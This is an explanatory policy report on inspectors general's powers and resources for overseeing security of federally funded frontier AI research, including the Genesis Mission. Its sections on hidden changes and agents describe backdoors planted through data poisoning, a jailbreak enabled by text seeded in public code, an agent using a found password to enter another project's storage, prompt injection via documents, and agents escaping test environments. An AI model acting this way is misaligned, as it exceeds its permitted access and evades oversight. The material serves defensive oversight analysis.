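# Do inspectors general have the resources to oversee the security of federally funded frontier AI research?

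## What is an inspector general, and what can one do?

An inspector general (IG) leads independent audits, inspections and investigations within a United States federal agency. The IG's staff and budget make up the office of inspector general (OIG). Congress created these offices to find and prevent waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement in government programmes. There were 70 statutory IGs in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Several work in agencies that fund research on frontier AI, meaning AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An IG can check, independently of agency management, whether the agency and its contractors protect that research from theft and misuse.

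Congress created several inspectors general before it passed the Inspector General Act of 1978. It gave the State Department an "inspector general and comptroller" in 1959. In 1976 it created an IG for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, after its own investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit units there. It gave the Department of Energy an IG when it founded that department in 1977. The 1978 Act created 12 more. The Senate committee behind the Act thought auditors had a conflict of interest when they worked for the person whose programmes they audited, and it wanted to remove that conflict.

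Congress has amended the Act several times, and it is now chapter 4 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The Act sets up each office to audit and investigate its agency's programmes and operations, recommend policies that make them more efficient and less open to fraud, and keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems.

### Appointment, supervision and removal

The President nominates inspectors general at Cabinet departments and other large agencies, and the Senate confirms them. These agencies include the Department of Energy, NASA and the Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025). At smaller agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, the agency head appoints the inspector general. The Congressional Research Service counts 35 posts filled by each method.

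The U.S. Code requires the President to ignore political affiliation when choosing an IG and to consider only the candidate's integrity and proven ability in a relevant field. The relevant fields are law, investigations, public administration, management analysis, auditing, accounting and financial analysis. The list does not include engineering or computer security, so the law does not require these IGs to know those subjects, though they can hire people who do.

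An IG reports to both the agency head and Congress. The IG works under the agency head's "general supervision", which the head may delegate only to the official next in rank. This supervision is limited because neither official may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, with some exceptions for national security. The agency head needs the IG's findings to fix problems, and Congress needs them to check whether the agency head has done so. Congress knew in 1978 that reporting to both would cause friction, but judged the benefits well worth it.

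The President may remove a presidentially appointed inspector general without showing misconduct. The main check is that the President must give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days in advance, and since 2022 those reasons must be detailed and specific to the case. Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability* recounts that the President removed 17 inspectors general without that notice in January 2025. A judge later found the removals unlawful but reinstated nobody. Agency heads who appoint their own inspector general may also remove that person, again with notice to Congress. When the post of a presidentially appointed inspector general falls vacant, a designated deputy normally takes over as acting inspector general.

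### Audits, inspections and investigations

An OIG does three main kinds of work. In a performance audit, staff examine how well a programme works, or whether it complies with the rules, often across many sites. An inspection, which some offices call an evaluation, usually has a narrower subject, such as one facility or one aspect of a programme. In an investigation, agents look into the conduct of a particular employee, contractor or grantee, which may lead to criminal prosecution, dismissal or a ban on further government contracts.

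The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs has used audits, inspections and investigations to examine how long veterans wait for medical care. Auditors examined waiting times at several medical facilities in one regional network. Inspectors reviewed access to care and its quality at one facility. Investigators pursued allegations that employees at another had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. In research security, the protection of research against theft, foreign interference and misuse, an audit might cover how a department guards AI models at all its laboratories. An inspection might cover the access controls at one laboratory, and a criminal investigation might concern a researcher whom colleagues suspect of copying files for a foreign buyer.

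Audits, inspections and investigations also differ in how much evidence and documentation they require. Auditors follow the government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which are written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Inspectors and investigators follow separate standards issued by the inspectors general's own council. The Congressional Research Service explains that the audit standards require more depth in evidence and documentation. An audit organisation must also monitor the quality of its audits and summarise the results every year, while the inspection standards do not require such a summary. An inspection is therefore often less demanding than an audit, though the two can overlap in scope.

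An IG chooses only some of this work. Some reviews come from the IG's own judgement of where the risks lie, others from requests by Congress, and others from laws that require regular reviews. For example, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must evaluate that department's information security every year. IGs must also audit their agencies' financial statements or hire an outside auditor to do it. An office has to staff these duties before it can take up a new subject on its own initiative.

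### Powers, and the main limit on them

Most of an inspector general's other powers depend on access to information. Under section 406 of the U.S. Code chapter, an IG is entitled to timely access to all records, reports, documents and other materials that are available to the agency and relate to its programmes. Another law can narrow this right only if it expressly refers to the inspector general and limits the access. The DHS Secretary can also withhold sensitive national-security material but must give the IG written reasons, as the DHS inspector general explained in a letter to Congress, *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026).

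An IG can subpoena documents, electronic data and physical objects from outside the federal government, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena. An IG must obtain federal agencies' records by other means. This general subpoena power does not allow an IG to compel a private person to sit for an interview. According to the General Services Administration's Office of Inspector General, the 2009 economic stimulus law gave IGs additional authority to interview contractors' employees, but only in matters that involved the stimulus money.

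Section 406 also lets inspectors general choose their own staff, put witnesses under oath and ask other government agencies for help. With authority from the Attorney General, their investigators may carry firearms, make arrests and execute search warrants. An IG may hire experts by the day and, to the extent that Congress has already appropriated the money, pay outside bodies for audits and studies. An office with nobody who understands the defences of a large computing cluster can therefore lawfully bring in someone who does, if it has the money.

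Each IG must also complete a report on the preceding six months by April 30 and October 31 each year, and the agency head must send it to Congress within 30 days. Section 405 of the U.S. Code chapter on IGs requires the report to cover significant problems, recommendations that the agency has not yet carried out, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence. The law expressly counts budget constraints "designed to limit the capabilities of the Office" as interference, so an IG can use the report to object formally to being underfunded.

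An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head at once rather than wait for the half-yearly report. The agency head must then send the IG's report to Congress within seven calendar days. People in the field call this a seven-day letter. An IG who has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law must also tell the Attorney General promptly.

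What an inspector general cannot do is order the agency to change anything. The process after an audit shows how this works:

1. The IG sends the recommendation to the agency head and to the relevant committees of Congress, and posts the document online within three days, except for information that the law protects from disclosure.
2. The agency's management has six months to make a "management decision", its final response to the findings.
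3. If management agrees to act, it has 12 months from the date of the report to finish.
4. If it misses that deadline, the IG lists the matter in every semiannual report until the work is complete.

Management may also decide that no action is necessary. The matter then counts as closed, and the IG's remedy is to record the disagreement in the next semiannual report. If auditors found that a laboratory kept a powerful AI model on a poorly protected server, they could tell the head of the department, Congress and, as far as secrecy rules allow, the public. They would have to rely on one of these to act, because they could not disconnect the server, suspend the project or fine the laboratory themselves.

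### Contractors, grantees and private research

Much federal research takes place outside government offices. Companies and universities run most of the Department of Energy's laboratories under contract. An inspector general can audit and investigate this work because section 404 of the U.S. Code chapter on inspectors general assigns to the IG all audits and investigations "relating to the programs and operations of the establishment", meaning the agency. That wording covers a contractor that carries out an agency's programme or a university that spends its grant. The inspector general of the National Archives, for instance, has audited how that agency oversaw selected recipients' use of grant money.

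An IG can also get a contractor's files in two other ways. The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title allows an IG to subpoena contractor records that the agency has a right to examine, including those on a contract's proposal, pricing and performance. The rules that govern an award can also grant access directly. For example, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Access to records* (1985), a rule on audits of grants and contracts, names the department's inspector general and the head of GAO among those with access. If an agency writes security duties into a contract, checking whether the contractor met them is a check on performance. Without such duties, auditors may still examine the agency's decision to leave them out, but they have much less to hold the contractor to.

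The same wording in section 404 also limits an inspector general's authority. A company that trains an AI model with its own money, on its own computers and for its own customers is not carrying out any agency's programme, so no inspector general has a general mandate to audit how it guards the model, however large the company or dangerous the model. If the company then takes a federal contract, an inspector general can review the work under that contract but not the company's other research. The limits are harder to draw when a company brings a privately developed model into a joint project with a government laboratory. The agreement between them will probably determine much of what an auditor can see.

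An inspector general's jurisdiction is also limited to its own agency. The DHS inspector general evaluates information security only at DHS, and the Department of Defense has separate inspectors general for four of its intelligence agencies in addition to the department-wide one. When several agencies fund the same line of research, each inspector general oversees only its own agency's part. Congress has at times created special inspectors general to oversee a subject across agencies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but the Congressional Research Service reports that none is operating now.

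### GAO, CIGIE and the agency's own security office

GAO does similar work from within the legislative branch. Its head, the Comptroller General, has a separate right to agency information under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can make a written request, and the agency head then has 20 days to respond. GAO can compare many agencies in one review, while an OIG stays with a single agency and can get to know its programmes more closely over the years.

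The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the inspectors general. Congress established it in 2008, and all statutory IGs are members. Most of its money comes from contributions by the member offices. It trains IG staff, organises peer reviews between their offices, looks into allegations against IGs and runs oversight.gov, a public library of their reports. CIGIE occasionally publishes reports on problems that several agencies share, but the rights of access and subpoena in section 406 belong to each inspector general.

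An agency's security office, by contrast, is part of management. Its staff vet employees, guard classified information and look for foreign spies. An inspector general tests whether they do this well. The DHS Office of Inspector General, for example, opened an audit of how the department's intelligence office conducts counterintelligence investigations. An inspector general who helped design or run a security programme would later have to audit his or her own work.

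### Five kinds of resources

To oversee the security of research, an inspector general needs money, staff, skills, access and authority, and the word "resources" covers all five.

Money means the funds Congress appropriates for the office. Inspectors general at large agencies have separate accounts, which makes it hard for the agency to divert their funds. The law does not require separate accounts at smaller agencies. Each IG also submits a budget estimate, and the President's budget must show that original estimate beside the amount the President requests. If the President's amount would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the IG may say so in a comment that goes to Congress.

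Staff means the number of people at work, which the government counts in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Skills are what those people know. For example, an auditor who can trace a payment may be unable to judge whether a computing cluster is secure. Access covers records, computer systems and sites, as well as the clearances that secret work requires. Authority is the legal power to examine a given body or activity. More money can pay for staff and, through outside contracts, for skills, but it does not give the office jurisdiction over a privately funded laboratory or access to a database that an agency refuses to share.

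## What frontier AI research does the government pay for, and what needs protecting?

Private companies build the most capable AI models and pay for most of that work themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that companies also lead in developing AI for science and often have more computing power, talent and money than federal research does. It puts industry's recent investment in new data centres at over $100 billion.

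The federal government pays for little of the training of frontier models. It mostly funds research that uses such models or builds more specialised ones. National laboratories run supercomputers and train scientific models on them. The Department of Defense buys AI systems from companies and funds its own research. Universities receive grants, and researchers outside government get time on federal computers.

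Much of this work is not frontier AI in the strict sense. A model that predicts how a reactor will behave may be the best of its kind but do nothing else. IFP expects that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for many of the government's scientific goals, so laboratories will have to build their own models. A laboratory may still use a company's frontier model to write code, plan experiments or operate the specialised model.

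### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the government's main programme for using AI in science. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with *Executive Order 14363*, which compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order makes the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the programme within his department. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the programme at the Department of Energy, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission Platform*.

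The core of the programme is the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy must build and operate. It is to connect:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure cloud computing
- AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction
- scientific datasets, including some that belong to companies
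- robotic laboratories and manufacturing tools that AI can direct.

Part of this already exists as the American Science Cloud, which links models, data and computers across the department's laboratories. The first funding round gives 342 organisations access to it, including universities, companies and laboratories, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Sharing saves researchers from building separate systems, but one stolen account could give an intruder access to resources at several laboratories unless the department keeps those resources separate. IFP recommends systems that give each user only some of the data and models, so that partners can work together without seeing each other's sensitive material.

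### What the executive order requires on security

Section 3 of the order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for the platform's security. The Secretary must follow the rules on classified information, secure the supply chain and meet federal cybersecurity standards. The Secretary also had 120 days, until late March 2026, to develop a plan for bringing in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies, with cybersecurity measures that fit the risk.

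Section 5 requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules for data access and cybersecurity when partners outside the government use the programme's datasets, models and computers. The Secretary must also establish procedures for vetting everyone who seeks access.

These duties are broad, with no specific protections for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and no specific limits on what AI agents may do on the platform. The order is weaker for other agencies, calling only for methods that "encourage" those contributing data and infrastructure to adopt suitable security measures. The Secretary must report to the President every year on the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships, but the required topics do not include security. An auditor could use the order to check whether the Secretary wrote the plan and set up the vetting, but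 would need more detailed rules from elsewhere to judge whether either is good enough.

### Who takes part

The programme began with 26 scientific challenges and had 33 by July 2026, when other agencies joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the number of agencies as more than 15, while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) gives it as 20. The $5 billion is the sum of the participating agencies' commitments, not a new appropriation for the Department of Energy. The agencies are contributing research awards, datasets and facilities.

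The Department of Energy announced its first 278 Genesis Mission research projects on July 22, 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Because organisations other than the national laboratories lead more than two-thirds of the projects, the department's inspector general could not judge the whole programme's security by visiting the laboratories alone.

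The projects vary widely in size and sensitivity. The largest of the 278 is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities faster, more safely and at lower cost. Los Alamos National Laboratory leads another, on an autonomous AI system for testing and approving nuclear fuel. In October 2026 the department awarded a further $159 million to 12 larger projects (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). One of them will use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a physical system, to study how a fusion device operates.

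Companies had also committed a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support by November 2026, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The programme's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are among the companies that have signed memorandums of understanding with the department. IFP explains that consortium members contribute computing power or expertise and in return benefit from the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. This exchange is the main way privately built frontier models enter the programme, and it also gives companies access to government research.

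### What Congress has provided and what the President has requested

Most of the money for the Genesis Mission so far has come from the Department of Energy's ordinary research budget. Congress gave the department's Office of Science $8.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, $160 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That sum pays for all of the office's work, including particle accelerators and climate research, so the amount the government spends on AI is much smaller. A separate 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill, provided $150 million for civilian work on AI for science. It also gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons.

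In December 2025, the department announced $320 million in awards for the American Science Cloud, for a group developing scientific AI models, and for related projects. It then offered about $293 million for research teams. These awards draw largely on the appropriations above, so adding them to that total would count much of the same money twice.

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the President requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. According to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, the office would support the Genesis Mission and set up several AI supercomputers. The same budget would cut the Office of Science's funding to $7.1 billion.

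Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. The House bill, as published by Congress, would instead raise the Office of Science's funding to $8.525 billion. The House committee supports the Genesis Mission but wants more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million.

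None of these 2027 figures had become law by late November 2026. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap measure that ran until December 11. Its leaders have not published a total cost for the programme. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, said in April that it was hard to define "exactly how much it is we need".

### The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation

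The Department of Defense expects to commit over $200 million to the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is a plan, and that year's budget was still unsettled in November. Emil Michael, who leads the department's research and engineering, named quantum computing, biomanufacturing and digital twins among the department's interests. Some of the work is highly sensitive. The department and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI agents to speed up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*.

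The Department of Defense also buys AI from companies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an analysis in which the potential value of the department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, and the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. The department quickly became a major customer, but these figures are a poor measure of its research spending today because they are three years old, potential value can be much more than the department pays, and the contracts cover logistics and intelligence analysis as well as the development of new systems.

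The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research mostly at universities, and AI is only one of the fields it supports. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that NSF's whole budget was about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026, and that the President requested $4.0 billion for 2027. For the Genesis Mission, NSF has announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds, where researchers will run experiments, and $100 million for datasets that AI systems can use.

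Secrecy matters less for much of the research the NSF funds than for weapons research, because university scientists generally intend to publish their results. But anyone who trains a model on a public dataset still needs to know that nobody has tampered with the data.

### What needs protecting

Federally funded AI research needs confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, and integrity, which means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. The research also needs controls on what AI agents can do.

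Model weights are the most obvious target. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and without the owner's restrictions on its use. For example, a laboratory might train a model to assess nuclear fuel and keep the weights on a shared server. An employee with more access than the job required could copy the weights and pass them to a foreign laboratory.

The risk of using a company's frontier model depends on where the model runs. The weights stay with the company if government scientists send their questions to its servers, but if the company installs the model on a laboratory's supercomputer, the laboratory has to guard the weights too.

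In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems ranked first in importance, and hardware that protects weights, code and data while a model is running ranked fourth. The ranking reflects expert opinion, and the paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

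Training methods can be worth stealing even when the weights are safe. They include the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the knowledge of which experiments failed. A researcher who left a fusion project with this information could help a competitor build a similar model more cheaply. Methods are also harder to protect than a file, because staff remember much of this information and may legitimately publish part of it.

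The data may be more sensitive than the model. In one Genesis project, the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine veterans' health records with genetic data from its Million Veteran Program and use Department of Energy supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. A thief who took those records could expose private medical information, and veterans can't change their genomes as they could a password. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the department would have to control access to the model as well.

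### Hidden changes to a model

An attacker may want to change a model rather than steal it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A common form of subversion is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, and then do something harmful. For example, an attacker might tamper with an AI coding assistant so that it writes insecure software only for government projects.

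Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model the unwanted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed just 250 malicious documents to backdoor models ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more documents. This is worrying because developers collect far more data for larger models, which makes a few hundred bad documents harder to find. But the experiment did not include frontier models, so 250 documents may not be enough to backdoor them.

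Banerjee and Aarne also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. This let users get around the model's safety restrictions, though the researcher had not broken into the company.

The Genesis Mission is exposed to data poisoning because it gathers data from many agencies, universities and companies. A contributor could alter simulation results so that a model underestimated the stress on a reactor part under certain conditions. Ordinary tests might miss the error if they did not cover those conditions. The executive order requires the Department of Energy to track where its initial data and models came from. Good records would help investigators trace a suspicious dataset, but they cannot show that a dataset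 from a trusted source is clean.

### AI agents that exceed their limits

Agents create a further problem because they can take actions. The Genesis Mission plans to use them to test hypotheses, run research workflows and direct experiments, which requires access to data, software and sometimes laboratory equipment. Containing an agent means limiting that access to what its task requires.

Suppose researchers ask an AI agent to improve a simulation on a laboratory's supercomputer. If the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter another project's storage, containment has failed, even if the agent was only looking for more data. An attacker could cause the same failure by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads. In 2026 several AI agents left the test environments meant to contain them, so laboratories cannot treat such a failure as a remote possibility.

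The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked detailed permission systems for agents third in importance. They also wanted developers to study how an advanced AI system might attack the computers it runs on. Many existing security programmes concentrate on outsiders and disloyal employees rather than on AI agents, which may hold valid credentials and work much faster than the people assigned to watch them.

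### The dispute over foreign researchers

Congress has been especially concerned with the people who work at the laboratories. On January 13, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. Their letter presents the ban as a way to protect the Genesis Mission (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026).

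The senators wrote that the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024, a number that excludes lawful permanent residents. They argued that vetting could not solve the problem, because there were more applicants than the department's counterintelligence office could handle and because China hides links to the Communist Party. They added that the Chinese government could force even researchers who do not work for it to hand over what they had learned.

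Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June, objecting that the department still allowed access. Their letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) lists about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. It does not make clear whether these groups overlap, so their sum may overstate the number of people. Neither letter gives a number for people working on AI or identifies a theft from the Genesis Mission.

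There are grounds for concern about espionage. MeriTalk, reporting on the January letter, noted that the FBI has opened several investigations into spying for China connected with the laboratories. It also cited a private intelligence report that traced 162 Chinese nationals who returned to Chinese universities and research institutions after working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. Returning home is not evidence of theft, and the FBI has said the threat comes from the Chinese government's programmes and policies, not from Chinese people.

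The Department of Energy objected to an earlier ban that senators proposed in 2024. A spokesperson told FYI, a science policy news service, that the ban would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories". Many foreign visitors presumably came to use scientific facilities that the department has long opened to outside researchers.

Geraldine Richmond, who oversaw 13 of the laboratories as under secretary until January 2025, argued to a Senate committee for a more selective policy, with controls that depend on the sensitivity of the research (*Testimony of Dr. Geraldine Richmond*, 2025). She said that people born abroad make up a substantial part of the American scientific workforce and that the country should remain attractive to them. The department already had a risk matrix that grades research topics red, yellow or green, with stricter controls for more sensitive topics. Laboratories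 apply it when people from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea ask for access.

Congress had by then adopted a narrower ban. Since April 2025, citizens of those four countries have needed a waiver from the Secretary to enter National Nuclear Security Administration laboratories. In August 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed extending such a ban to all 17 national laboratories and adding Cuba to the list. His bill, the GATE Act, would still allow waivers but require the department to tell Congress about each one within 30 days, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

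A ban would reduce the number of people whom the Chinese government could pressure in this way, but the laboratories would lose some capable scientists. It would do nothing about an American employee who sells model weights, a hacker working from abroad, poisoned data or an AI agent with too much access. The laboratories would need strong controls on data, models and agents with or without a ban.

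## Who oversees the security of that research?

No single body oversees the security of federally funded AI research. The laboratory, company or university doing the research protects it from day to day. The agency funding it sets the rules and has its own security staff. The agency's inspector general, GAO and congressional committees examine how well this works.

| Layer | What it does | Main limit |
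|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, company or university | Guards the servers, hands out accounts, supervises its staff | Checks its own work |
| Funding agency's security and counterintelligence offices | Set rules, vet people, look for spies | Belong to the management that runs the programme |
| Agency's inspector general | Audits, inspects and investigates the agency and those it pays | Covers one agency and cannot order changes |
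| GAO | Reviews one or many agencies for Congress | Cannot order changes |
| Committees of Congress | Pass laws, provide money, hold hearings, demand documents | Divide the subject among many committees |

The upper layers of oversight depend heavily on the lower ones. To check how a laboratory guards a model, auditors would normally ask the agency for its rules and the laboratory for its access logs and test results. If the agency wrote no rules and the laboratory kept no logs, the auditors could report that, but they would struggle to find out whether anyone had copied the model.

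### The split inside the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy calls a company or university that runs one of its laboratories a management and operating contractor. The laboratories also work for other agencies and outside clients, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. One laboratory may therefore hold models that belong to several sponsors.

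Inside the department, a computer system's classification affects who reviews it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires the OIG to evaluate the unclassified cybersecurity programme every year (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2025). The office also hired the accounting firm KPMG to audit the department's financial statements for fiscal year 2025, and information technology controls were considered as part of that audit, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026).

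The department has also had an internal office responsible for evaluating classified and unclassified computer security across the department, according to an archived page from about 2009, the Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Security Evaluations*. Its staff scanned sites from outside and made controlled attempts to break in. Its work on unclassified systems overlapped with the OIG's, but the office was part of the department's management. Its name and place in the department may have changed since the page was published.

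The annual evaluation is a minimum. The inspector general also has general authority over the department's programmes, including classified systems. The OIG could audit a classified computing cluster if it had staff with the right clearances and time left over from its required work.

The division matters for AI because models can be copied between systems. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on an unclassified supercomputer and then copies it to a classified one for weapons research. The OIG's annual evaluation covers the unclassified machine, and the internal reviewers cover the classified one. Each could find no problems with its own system while the original weights remained on the less protected machine.

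### Defence, intelligence and university research

The Department of Defense inspector general oversees the whole department, including its research agencies and contractors. This authority clearly extends to AI, since the office's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2025) examined governance and acquisition at the Pentagon's central AI office.

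More than one inspector general oversees intelligence work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, is part of the Department of Defense but has its own inspector general. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community covers the programmes that the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. If the NSA and the Director's office ran a joint AI project with defence money, the inspectors general of the NSA, the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community could each have a claim to review some of it. They would have to agree on how to divide the work, or risk asking the same people for the same records.

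A university with grants from the NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense answers to three inspectors general under three sets of award terms.

### What the President's June 2026 directives assign

President Trump signed two directives in June 2026 that divided much of the government's AI security work among agencies. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking and with the release of powerful commercial models. Its main assignments are:

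- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
- The NSA's director uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The same three agencies design a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
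- CISA issues binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems, while the Secretary of War (the order's title for the Secretary of Defense) strengthens that department's own systems.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws.

The order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. It gives the Department of Energy no task, although CISA's directives could still affect the department's civilian systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

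The companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has more to do with federally funded research. It directs the Secretary of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security. The Secretary must also work with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to set up exchanges of data and models among national security agencies. These exchanges could save researchers considerable work, but they may also put one agency's model weights on another agency's computers.

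The same four officials must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet employees and improving the security of data centres. They are also meant to counter distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. The memorandum does not require companies to take part.

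The most useful task for auditors is probably the writing of a joint strategy that sets "baseline AI security practices" for the national security enterprise, because it would give inspectors general a definite standard to test against. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director had until early October 2026 to write the strategy and send it to the White House for review. The enterprise includes any agency that develops or uses national security systems, which should include the nuclear weapons laboratories. Most university research under NSF grants probably falls outside it.

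Neither directive mentions inspectors general. They can still review any of this work because their authority comes from statute, but none of them has to check whether agencies met the deadlines or whether the new practices are effective. The memorandum holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for some of its obligations. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who grants an exception must report it to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the agency's inspector general or Congress.

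Some of the offices with new tasks are short-staffed. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which the order calls for consulting at nearly every step, had a few dozen employees.

### The senators' question

In a letter on August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to name the agencies and officials who evaluate a frontier model's risks and decide on its development, release and export, and on foreigners' access to it (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly signed the letter and requested an answer within 30 days.

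The senators had reason to ask because the Department of Commerce had ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the suspension, had given Commerce only a consulting role in reviewing frontier models, so the written division of tasks was a poor guide to which department would act.

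The letter was mostly about commercial models. The senators did not send it to the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense, and they did not ask about inspectors general. Even a full reply might not have established who checks the security of a model the government paid for.

### A thinly staffed layer at the Pentagon

In October 2026 GAO published evidence on the management layer, whose work inspectors general test. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's report to Congress, examines "Responsible AI", the Department of Defense's approach to making its AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. A small division in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office helps the rest of the department apply this approach. Officials there told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

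That division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, four years after the department issued the plan. A council meant to help offices solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

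GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

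These figures are only indirect evidence about research security, because the division works on testing, monitoring and policy, while other offices are responsible for protecting model weights from spies. But its vacancies still make an inspector general's job harder. An auditor checking whether an AI system stays within its limits would first look for the department's own tests and monitoring records. If seven of the ten positions for promoting that work are vacant, the auditor is more likely to find gaps in the records and would need more technical staff to fill them.

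The Department of Defense agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. Senators Jack Reed, Warner and Coons had written on September 21 that they feared agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of AI governance.

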